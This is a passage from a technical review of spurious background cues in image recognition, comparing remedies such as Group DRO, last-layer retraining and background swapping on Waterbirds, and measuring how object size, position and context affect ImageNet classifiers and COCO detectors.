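4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, the loss is 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each of the other groups, and η is 0.5, a large value chosen for illustration. After one example from each group, the weight of waterbirds on land is 0.46 and each of the other weights is 0.18. Waterbirds on land now have over twice as much influence on training as any other group, and their weight keeps growing until their loss falls.

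This does little for a network that can memorise its training set, because once the loss is almost zero in every group, reweighting the groups has little effect. Without extra regularisation, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds, and on the CelebA portraits it did no better than ordinary training. The strong parameter penalty that had harmed ordinary training raised Group DRO to 84.6% on Waterbirds. The smallest group was still 15.4 points less accurate in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is its size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

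After a wider search for good settings, Group DRO scored 91.4% on the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Simply sampling training images equally from all four groups gave 88.0% on the worst group, so most of the gain did not require the min-max objective.

Group DRO needs a background label for every training image, but it can still help when the labels are imperfect. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 78.9% with these groups and 86.7% with the correct ones, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training.

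The method also relies on the few training examples of a rare group being typical of that group in use. Jo and colleagues tested this on CelebA by splitting the data so that no blond man wore glasses in training and all of them did in the test. Group DRO scored 59.8%, and their extension scored 72.1%. The extension trains the last layer on the most harmful small change to each image's internal features, and allows larger changes in smaller groups. A similar change to Waterbirds, in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test, did much less damage, and Group DRO still scored 91.7%.

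### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network turns the features computed by earlier layers into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network that relied on backgrounds had also learned features of the birds. A ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual pictures and 93.7% when the birds were shown on plain grey. A second network, trained only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, went from 38.4% to 94.0%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Both networks could recognise the birds, but they gave the background too much weight when it conflicted with the bird.

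Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy, deep feature reweighting, is to train a network as usual, then replace its last layer and train only the new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. They took this set from the validation images, trained on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method needs background labels only for the validation images, and retraining one layer takes minutes even on a dataset the size of ImageNet.

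These results qualify the theory of gradient starvation, in which a strong cue leaves little gradient for learning a weak one. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When both halves predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on pictures whose halves disagreed. With a new last layer, they could still identify the bottom image accurately if it was a digit or a piece of clothing. For photographs of cars and trucks, this worked well only if the original training set had included some pictures whose halves disagreed. A network can therefore learn a weak cue without using it, though it may not learn a cue well if another is much easier.

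Most of the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they started with useful features. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added cues, such as a coloured tint and a border. Retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%.

### Swapping the backgrounds

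Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need some images that break the usual pairing of bird and background, such as waterbirds on land. Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap creates such images. For Waterbirds, one person spent a little over four hours marking which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contained the bird in 287 images. A small network learned from these to find the birds in the remaining images. A second program filled the hole each bird left in its background. During training, the system rotated, resized and shifted each bird a little and pasted it onto a random background. It drew equally often from the backgrounds of waterbirds and landbirds, so nobody had to label the backgrounds.

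Roder and Schweighofer trained each method twice, first on the full training set and then without the 240 exceptions. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier augmentation method, using exact outlines of all birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
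| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

When the data contained no exceptions, Group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training. The network may still have represented the bird features, as in the test on grey backgrounds, but nothing in the data would have made the last layer favour them over the background. With exceptions, Group DRO reached 82.2%, well below the 91.4% in the original work, probably in part because Roder and Schweighofer used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

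The markings don't have to be precise, but marking too much is better than marking too little. Accuracy fell only slightly when the markings included every square that touched the bird, but sharply when they included only squares wholly inside it. Filling the holes with the average colour of the background, instead of a realistic continuation of the scene, lowered accuracy by about two points.

AutoBackSwap removes only background cues. A red can at Plant A is still red when pasted onto another stretch of belt, so swapping backgrounds would not stop a recogniser from sorting by colour.

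### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns P(y | x), the probability of a label given the image. Li, Kumar and Pathak propose learning P(x | y) instead, which describes what images of each class look like. A model of waterbird images has to account for the bird as well as the water, so it cannot reach a low training loss with the background alone. The system then uses Bayes' rule to classify an image, picking the class with the largest P(x | y) P(y).

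For images, Li, Kumar and Pathak use a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from pictures. They add noise to the picture to be classified and have the model predict that noise twice, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". They repeat this with different noise and choose the label that gives the smaller average error.

The generative classifier needs no background labels or prior knowledge of the cue, and Li, Kumar and Pathak chose their settings without using worst-group accuracy. It scored 79.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for ordinary training and 31.6% for last-layer retraining with balanced classes but no background labels. They trained all these models from scratch, so the 79.4% is not comparable with the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained from a network with ImageNet training. The advantage was much smaller on CelebA,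 where the generative classifier scored 69.4% and class-balanced retraining 68.9%. Classification is also slow because the model must run many times for every class, which would matter on a moving belt.

### Scarce data and a strong correlation

Waterbirds has a balanced validation set, which makes it easier to choose good settings for a remedy. A validation set taken from an ordinary training set has the same correlation as the training set and very few exceptions. If it contains five waterbirds on land, a single picture changes the accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points.

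Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five remedies under these conditions, on both synthetic and real images. Training data were scarce, the correlation was very strong, and it was present in the validation data too. Two of the remedies were Group DRO and last-layer retraining. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's answers:

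- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it from every image's features.
- RR-ClArC penalises the network during training if its answer changes along that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation makes small changes to an image that reverse the network's answer, and uses such altered images to break the correlation in the training data.

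The three explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining, and counterfactual knowledge distillation improved results most consistently. Bender helped to develop that method, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the comparison. To treat all methods alike, Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the cue, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training.

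Every method except counterfactual knowledge distillation needed group labels. Delzer and Bender tested these methods with both the true labels and labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which pixels influenced the network's answers. SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. The validation data also lacked exceptions, which made it unreliable for choosing between models or settings, so even a good method would be hard to apply.

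### Two cues at once

Waterbirds has one deliberate spurious cue, but photographs usually contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argue that a remedy for one cue can increase a network's reliance on another. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car in the middle of a scene with another object to its right. The task is to separate urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, the background and the second object each match the class 95% of the time. For example, a sedan may appear in an alley with a fire hydrant, and a truck on a forest road with a cow. The two cues vary independently within each class, so both fail to match the class in only 0.25% of the training images.

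The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost when one or both cues were unusual, compared with its accuracy on the usual mix of images.

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
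| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for only one cue, Group DRO reduced the loss from that cue and more than doubled the loss from the other. Methods that try to infer the groups had a similar problem. Just Train Twice trains a first network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. After one pass through the data, the first network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Stopping the first network after one pass therefore reduced the loss from unusual backgrounds to 8.1 points but raised the loss from unusual objects to 13.3. Stopping it after two passes gave a loss of 23.3 points from unusual backgrounds and 5.3 from unusual objects.

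Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose a remedy called the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, such as those with the background or the second object swapped. Another layer estimates which alteration an image resembles and weights the other layers' outputs accordingly. Engineers must know what the cues are, but they don't need to label them in individual images.

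Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found an unintended cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set do, and a standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% across all classes. Their ImageNet-W test places a similar transparent watermark on every validation image. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average fall across the models they tested was 10.7 points. Versions of CLIP still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, despite their much larger training sets.

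ImageNet gives much weaker support than UrbanCars to the claim that reducing a model's reliance on one cue increases its reliance on others. The watermark raised carton accuracy by 30 points with ordinary training of the last layer, and by 36 points after training on restyled images to reduce reliance on texture. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. Training against the watermark increased the accuracy lost when backgrounds changed only from 5.19 to 5.34 points.

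In Alavi's proposed explanation of the UrbanCars pattern, reliance on the second cue doesn't increase. In a simplified linear model, a feature that agrees with the label with probability ρ has a strength of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The model adds the strengths of the features that favour the right answer, subtracts those that favour the wrong one, and is correct if the result is positive. Suppose the shape of the car is 90% reliable in training, so its strength is 2.2, and the background and object are each 95% reliable, so each has a strength of 2.9. When the shape points to the right class, the totals are as follows.

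| Picture | No cue removed | Background removed | Both cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Only the background unusual | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Only the object unusual | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both cues unusual | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

When only the object is unusual, the background at first cancels its effect. Removing the background cue therefore makes the answer wrong, although the weight on the object is unchanged. The worst total still improves, from −3.7 to −0.7. UrbanCars shows the same pattern. With labels for either cue alone, Group DRO raised accuracy on pictures with two unusual cues from about 29% to about 40%.

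Alavi tested this on photographs by giving Waterbirds images a watermark that agreed with the label 90% of the time. Training with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was unusual from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In this account, a partial remedy is still worth applying, provided engineers check every combination of cues, not just the one they set out to fix.

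The account does not cover all of Li, Evtimov and colleagues' results. CutMix, a general-purpose method that pastes pieces of one training image into another, raised the loss from unusual backgrounds in UrbanCars to 45.0 points and the loss from two unusual cues to 86.5. The worst case also became worse, so some training methods probably do make a network rely more on a cue.

Removing the known cues doesn't protect against the unknown ones either. When Alavi removed four of the eight cues added to a version of the cats-and-dogs test, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four were misleading. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, looks for further cues by making many kinds of edit and finding which ones change the network's output. It checks a sample for edits that have damaged the object, then retrains the network on the edited images. The check is important because, when only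 the background cue had been removed, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% if 5% of the edited Waterbirds pictures contained a bird of the wrong class.

PEEL scored 94.0% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars using exact edits, which are possible because the images in both datasets are made by pasting separate parts together. With edits made by an image generator, a version of PEEL that proposes its own cues scored 80.0% and 72.0%, respectively. On CelebA, where a cue can't simply be cut out of the image, it scored 42.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

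### Pasted birds and natural photographs

In a picture made by pasting a mallard onto a bamboo forest, the light on the bird may not match the scene, and nothing in the scene hides part of the bird. Good results on such pictures may not carry over to real photographs of birds, or to a belt where objects overlap. This problem is especially relevant to background swapping, because AutoBackSwap makes its training pictures in much the same way as Sagawa and colleagues made their test pictures. Its 93.0% may therefore overstate how well it would do on ordinary photographs.

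Rankings also change between datasets. Roder and Schweighofer tested models that had not been trained on Waterbirds. CLIP scored 31.5% on the worst group, while Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% with a written instruction to ignore the background and much less without it. On computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in unusual surroundings, CLIP scored between 79.6% and 92.4% on the worst group. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since "waterbird" is a rare word that contains "water", whereas breed names are common in captions.

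The artificial construction of Waterbirds allows firmer conclusions about causes than natural photographs would. A wild duck on land may be walking, further from the camera or in different light, and any of these could explain why a classifier misses it. In Waterbirds, the researchers chose the scene separately from the photograph of the bird. If a network recognises waterbirds far less often in front of a forest than in front of a lake, the change of scene is the cause. The grey backgrounds provide a further check by removing the scene and leaving the bird unchanged. Sagawa and colleagues could also balance their test set only because they made the pictures themselves. For CelebA, they were limited to the few blond men in the collection.

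*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, observes that a high score on tests of this kind confirms that a model avoids a known cue, but not that it uses relevant features instead. A classifier with 94% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends little on the background, but it might still separate gulls from sparrows by their white feathers, and accuracy on the four groups would not reveal this.

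## ImageNet photographs: objects made smaller or moved off centre

Waterbirds tests what happens when the background behind an object changes. How much a classifier relies on the background also depends on the object's size and position in the picture. Researchers have studied this mostly on ImageNet, which was used to pretrain many of the networks described so far. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and volleyball, and reserves 50,000 photographs for validation.

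### How people frame a picture

People usually point the camera at their subject, stand close enough for it to fill much of the frame, and choose a familiar side. *Objaverse* (2022), a collection of 3D models, gives the example of a television, which few people would photograph from the floor behind it. *Objaverse* rendered objects from 12 random directions, and classifiers did much worse on a random view than on the best of the 12. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the best-view score counted an object as recognised if any of the 12 answers was right.

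Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measured these habits in ImageNet with two scores for each class, based on the boxes that people had drawn around the objects:

centre score = average of 1 − ‖I − O‖_∞

size score = average of (h × w)/(H × W)

Here I and O are the centres of the image and the object, and the distance between them is the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. The box measures h by w and the image H by W. Most classes were highly centred, with objects that cover about half of the picture on average. Toyshops scored highest on both measures, volleyballs had the lowest centre score, and balance beams had the lowest size score.

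The researchers then removed the objects from the validation photographs, used a program to fill the holes, and tested a network on the resulting images. The network tended to name the missing object more often in classes whose objects are usually small and off centre. The correlation was weak, and a comparison between classes can't separate the effect of object size and position from other differences between classes such as volleyballs and toyshops.

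### Hard-Spurious-ImageNet

Fatima and colleagues built a test set called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to control object size and position directly. They cut the object's bounding box out of each photograph, filled the hole, and resized the background to 224 by 224 pixels. They then pasted the object back as a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide, which covers 6%, 14% or 25% of the picture. They placed it in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or a random one. These combinations make 12 groups, each with 50 test pictures per class. Even the largest objects cover only half as much of the picture as the average ImageNet object.

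The main comparison covered five models. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base are convolutional networks, Hiera and MViTv2 are transformers, and CoAtNet combines the two designs. ConvNeXt-Base was also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Object size, background and position | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | CoAtNet | Hiera | MViTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
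| Original photographs | 85.9 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| 25%, own, centre | 79.8 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| 25%, own, corner | 76.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 69.3 | 64.9 |
| 25%, random, centre | 67.4 | 55.9 | 45.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| 25%, random, corner | 60.9 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| 14%, own, centre | 74.4 | 62.2 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.4 |
| 14%, own, corner | 70.1 | 56.8 | 50.1 | 55.1 | 51.1 |
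| 14%, random, centre | 50.8 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 21.8 | 29.5 |
| 14%, random, corner | 46.5 | 24.2 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| 6%, own, centre | 59.6 | 45.8 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 41.4 |
| 6%, own, corner | 50.1 | 36.7 | 35.8 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| 6%, random, centre | 20.2 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 6%, random, corner | 15.0 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Shrinking an object and replacing its background do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. ConvNeXt loses 20 points when a central object shrinks from 25% to 6% of the picture on its own background, and 12 points when the background is replaced but the object stays at 25%. It loses 60 points when both change. The loss from replacing the background grows as the object gets smaller, from 12 points when the object covers 25% of the picture to 24 points at 14% and 39 points at 6%.

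Position has a smaller and less consistent effect than size. When an object covers a quarter of a random background, moving it from the centre to the corner lowers MViTv2's score by 10 points and barely changes ResNet-50's.

Accuracy fell further when the objects, mostly dogs, were placed on backgrounds from classes that a network can often identify from the background alone, such as bobsleds, geysers and snorkels. With the smallest objects in the corner, ConvNeXt got 1.0% right and the other four models got none. This version may exaggerate the problem, because the removal program left strong clues to the original class in some backgrounds, so the answer "bobsled" may describe something still in the picture.

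### Why the background takes over

In one of Fatima and colleagues' examples, ConvNeXt-Base recognised a tench, a freshwater fish, in the centre of a picture but answered "zucchini", the class that the background suggested, when the fish was off centre. In another, the network recognised a goldfish 112 pixels across but answered "sea lion" when it was 84 pixels across. In a third, ResNet-50 mistook a small stick insect outdoors for a whiptail, a kind of lizard. Most of ImageNet's whiptail photographs have similar surroundings.

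The effect of size follows from the way a classifier combines evidence. ResNet-50, for example, averages the features from all parts of the picture before its last layer. Suppose that each part of the picture covered by the object adds e to the score of the right class, and each part of the background adds b to the score of the background's class. If the object covers a fraction f of the picture, the right class wins only when

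f × e > (1 − f) × b

When the object fills 25% of the picture, the evidence from each part of it has to be more than 3 times as strong as that from each part of the background to outweigh the background overall. At 14% it has to be about 6 times as strong, and at 6%, 15 times. Real networks don't give each part equal weight, and a smaller object also shows less detail, but evidence from the object still has to outweigh evidence from the background.

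An average does not depend on position, so something else must explain the tench result. Objects rarely appear in the corners of ImageNet photographs, and networks tend to do worse at positions where they have seen few objects. However, the position of objects in the training photographs can't be the whole cause. Fatima and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered photographs with one whose training pictures had patches erased or pieces of other pictures mixed in. They tested both on random backgrounds, with objects that covered a quarter of the picture. The network trained on unaltered photographs scored 46.6% in both the centre and the corner, while the one trained on altered pictures scored 45.1% in the centre and 36.4% in the corner. The alterations did improve accuracy when objects appeared on their own backgrounds.

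Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, traced the competition between object and background inside a vision transformer. The model, ViT-B/16, combines evidence from a picture's 196 patches into a summary and computes its answer from that summary. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the right class. The right class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these errors. In the last layer, the patches moved closer to the object's class while the summary moved away from it.

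Bersch and colleagues tried to recover such answers with a rule that switched to the runner-up class when the two classes had similar scores but were unlike each other, and the patches supporting the runner-up formed a compact cluster. On 75,000 pictures, the rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, though this figure is probably optimistic because the researchers chose the rule's settings on the same pictures. As backgrounds became less suitable, most of the new errors were of another kind, in which the model recognised the object in few patches.

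### Training on small and off-centre objects

Fatima and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on pictures made by pasting objects onto backgrounds. Four-fifths of the 400 training pictures per class came from four easy groups, which showed objects of the two larger sizes on their own backgrounds. The hard groups showed objects of the two smaller sizes on random backgrounds, and the remaining groups were classed as medium.

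| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary further training | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |

Ordinary training on a mixture with only a few hard pictures produced most of the gain. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups added 2.2 points on the hard groups but lost about as much on the easy ones. Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training throughout.

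When all 12 groups supplied equal numbers of training pictures, ordinary training reached 54.5% accuracy on the smallest objects in the corner of random backgrounds, compared with 6.8% for the ResNet-50 in the main comparison. The objects were still recognisable at 56 pixels, so lack of detail can't account for most of the original failure. The 54.5% may not carry over to real photographs, because every object in training and testing was a pasted rectangle in one of two places, and the network may have learned to look for the rectangle.

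*ForAug* (2025) also recombines objects and backgrounds during training. It measured centre bias by placing objects in each cell of a 3 by 3 grid. Training on the recombined pictures made accuracy more even across the cells.

### Earlier tests of size, background and viewpoint

Roboticists already knew about problems with small objects. In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), a person held objects in front of a robot and moved them steadily away from its camera. Networks trained on ImageNet recognised the objects at close range but not far away.

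Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from backgrounds in nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. Networks trained only on backgrounds identified the class of the complete pictures 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of objects, the researchers could find at least one background that made a classifier answer with the background's class. This figure, the study's best known, is a worst case from a search through many backgrounds and is much higher than the ordinary error rate. On random backgrounds, networks trained on the nine classes were still right 54% to 78% of the time.

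Xiao and colleagues also compared objects pasted onto random backgrounds with objects pasted onto backgrounds from other images of the same class, so that both sets had the same traces of cutting and pasting. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with the random backgrounds. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy extracted more information from backgrounds, but misleading backgrounds reduced their accuracy less.

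Newer models still show this effect. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 of them, including versions of CLIP, by pasting objects onto backgrounds from which the original object had been removed. They used the last-layer weights of ten ImageNet classifiers to measure the distance between the pasted object's class and the background's original class, rather than only labelling backgrounds as matching or mismatched. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. Distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words produced a different curve, so the pattern depends on visual similarity as networks learn it. For a minority of backgrounds, mostly places made or used by people, accuracy rose with distance.

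Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* from new photographs rather than pasted images. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions about the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. The test set has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet itself. Most of the objects were still central and unobstructed, so the test did not remove the photographer's habit of centring the object.

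*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reanalysed the results and objected that the original researchers had run classifiers on whole cluttered scenes instead of on the box around each object. Part of the drop would then come from ambiguity about which object to name. Models with far more training data have since closed the gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a model trained on 5.4 billion captioned images scored 88.2% on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, compared with 85.4% on ImageNet itself. It scored 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes.

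### Finding the object first

If a small object loses to its surroundings, a system can look for the object before classifying it. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, do this in three steps:

1. A detector that doesn't need to know the classes draws boxes around likely objects. It gives each box a score w for how clearly it contains an object.
2. A classifier labels each cropped box and the whole picture separately, with a confidence p for each answer. The system keeps the box with the largest w × p.
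3. It compares this value with the confidence for the whole picture, multiplied by the highest w of any box, and returns the answer with the larger product.

When the chosen box is also the one with the highest w, the system compares CLIP's labels for the crop and the whole picture and takes the more confident one. In one example from the paper, CLIP labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%, so the system answers "apple". In another, CLIP labelled the crop "plug" with 46% confidence and the whole picture "car" with 80%, so the system correctly answers "car".

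The next table gives accuracy for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small network trained on ImageNet. The animal photographs come from CounterAnimal, which sorts the photographs of each species by whether the background is common or rare. Hard ImageNet contains 15 classes with strong links between object and background.

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Central part | Located object | Object and whole picture |
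|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Animals, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |

Combining the two answers was at least as accurate as using the whole picture on all five sets, and it gained 6 points on animals with rare backgrounds. Cropping every picture to its centre, without a detector, brought 5 of those 6 points and nearly all of the improvement on ObjectNet. This crop is a standard step that the whole-picture baseline leaves out. Photographers put objects in the middle, so the middle is a good guess at where the object is. Nobody centres the objects on a conveyor belt or a street, so a detector should have a larger advantage over a fixed crop there.

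SigLIP2, a model trained on captioned images, depended more on context. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 82.1% with the whole picture, 77.2% with only the located object and 82.4% with both. On animals with rare backgrounds, the figures were 82.4%, 83.0% and 84.3% respectively.

The detector sometimes chooses the wrong object. Janouskova and colleagues tested this by giving it the correct label to search for, which a system in use would not have. With these boxes and a classifier trained further on crops, the combination reached 85.5% on Hard ImageNet, compared with 79.2% with ordinary boxes. Adding the located object lowered a much larger supervised model's ImageNet accuracy from 90.1% to 89.3%, so better localisation matters most where the classifier is already strong.

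### Whether to suppress context or keep it

Many remedies for spurious cues try to make a classifier ignore the background. The strongest support for this in Janouskova and colleagues' results comes from Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures in which each breed has a different kind of background in testing than in training. Any use of context does harm on data like these. ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 37.9% with whole pictures and 94.3% with the dogs alone. Combining the two gave 83.0%, because the classifier was often confident about a wrong answer based on the background.

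Keeping the background can help identify mushrooms, because species grow in particular habitats and related specimens often appear together in a photograph. On the FungiTastic collection, cropping to the mushroom lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 45.0%, while the combination reached 48.2%. Janouskova and colleagues object to calling every link between object and background spurious, since some links remain true wherever the system is used. Xiao and colleagues estimated that their classifiers needed the background for about 35% of test pictures, and noted that people also use context when an object is blurred or distorted.

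As with colour and the crushed cans at Plant A, context is useful if the object is unclear and the link between context and class still holds in the target setting. A confidence score partly indicates whether the object is clear, but not whether the link has broken, as the result on Spawrious shows. Engineers have to check the link in the target setting. They can also supply context in a form that is easier to check. Janouskova and colleagues combined a classifier for cropped mushrooms with a written record of the habitat, which raised accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2%. If the link between species and habitat changes, engineers can correct the record's influence without retraining the classifier.

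### Secondary objects and faulty labels

A classifier's reliance on surroundings can also be measured in unaltered photographs, rather than artificial pictures like those in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed the 196 patches of a picture one at a time and recorded how much the model's confidence in the right class fell. Their index is the largest fall from removing a patch outside the object's box, divided by the largest fall from removing a patch inside it. If those falls are 0.20 and 0.10, the index is 2. A value above 1 suggests that the model depends more on something outside the box than on anything inside it.

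They tested three versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their training. On photographs that all three classified correctly, the average index was 0.64 for the version trained on labels throughout, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE first learned from unlabelled pictures, each in a different way. Training can therefore greatly change how much the same design depends on surroundings. For the label-trained version, the index was 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 patches and 0.51 when it covered 121 to 160. This agrees with the results on shrunken objects, although a small box also leaves more outside patches from which to pick the largest fall.

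Ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars had the highest averages in all three versions, between 2.6 and 5.0. Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred photographs with high values and traced some of those values to watermarks, like the one on ImageNet's photographs of cartons, and others to faulty labels. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the box covers only a few plants, while in another it covers the whole field. A model that responds to plants outside the smaller box is using a core feature, so the high index reflects an annotation error. Photographs labelled "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" can be almost identical, so a model cannot reliably tell them apart by focusing on the object. Changing how the model trains would not solve either problem, because the labels need correcting.

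Sports photographs contain real secondary objects, such as the players, uniforms and helmets that appear with balls and pucks. The models often responded to the people instead of the ball. Some balls cover only one of the image's 196 patches, so a classifier that ignored everything around the ball would have to identify it from that patch alone.

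## COCO street and household scenes: objects missed or misnamed in unusual surroundings

A classifier must label every picture, so the ImageNet models could fail only by giving the wrong label. In unusual surroundings, a detector may mislabel an object, but it may also miss the object and draw no box around it.

Much of the research on these errors uses COCO's photographs of everyday scenes, such as streets and kitchens. The labels cover 80 categories, including people, cars, cups and dogs, and the 2017 validation set has 36,781 labelled objects in 4,952 pictures.

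*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) was an early test of how detectors cope with unusual surroundings. The researchers cut objects out of some COCO pictures and pasted them into others at many positions, which they called object transplanting. In one living room, a leading detector of the time missed an elephant at several positions and labelled it a chair at another. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and relabel a chair as a couch. Across 29 pictures, the pasted object affected the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions, or 4.5% when the researchers left out positions where it covered part of another object. Pasting creates sharp edges as well as strange combinations, so the test could not show which of the two caused the errors.

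*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a newer version with computer-generated objects. The detector tested was Grounding DINO, which searches for whatever a written prompt describes. Whether it missed an object depended on where the object stood in the scene. The positions where it missed objects differed from scene to scene, and no single street scene was hardest.

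### The same objects in other styles

*COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 6,782 pictures of COCO's 80 categories, shown in bad weather or as paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, had an mAP of 37.4 on COCO and an average of 16.4 on COCO-O. It did best in bad weather (25.1) and worst on sketches (9.8).

Detectors that do well on COCO tend to do better on COCO-O too. To allow for this, Mao and colleagues calculated a score that they call effective robustness:

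ER = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

The slope of 0.45 comes from a line fitted to 11 older detectors. Faster R-CNN scores −0.4, so it does about as well on COCO-O as expected from its COCO result. The backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image, mattered most. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with a newer transformer raised Faster R-CNN's COCO-O score by 8.5 points, while changes to other parts had little effect.

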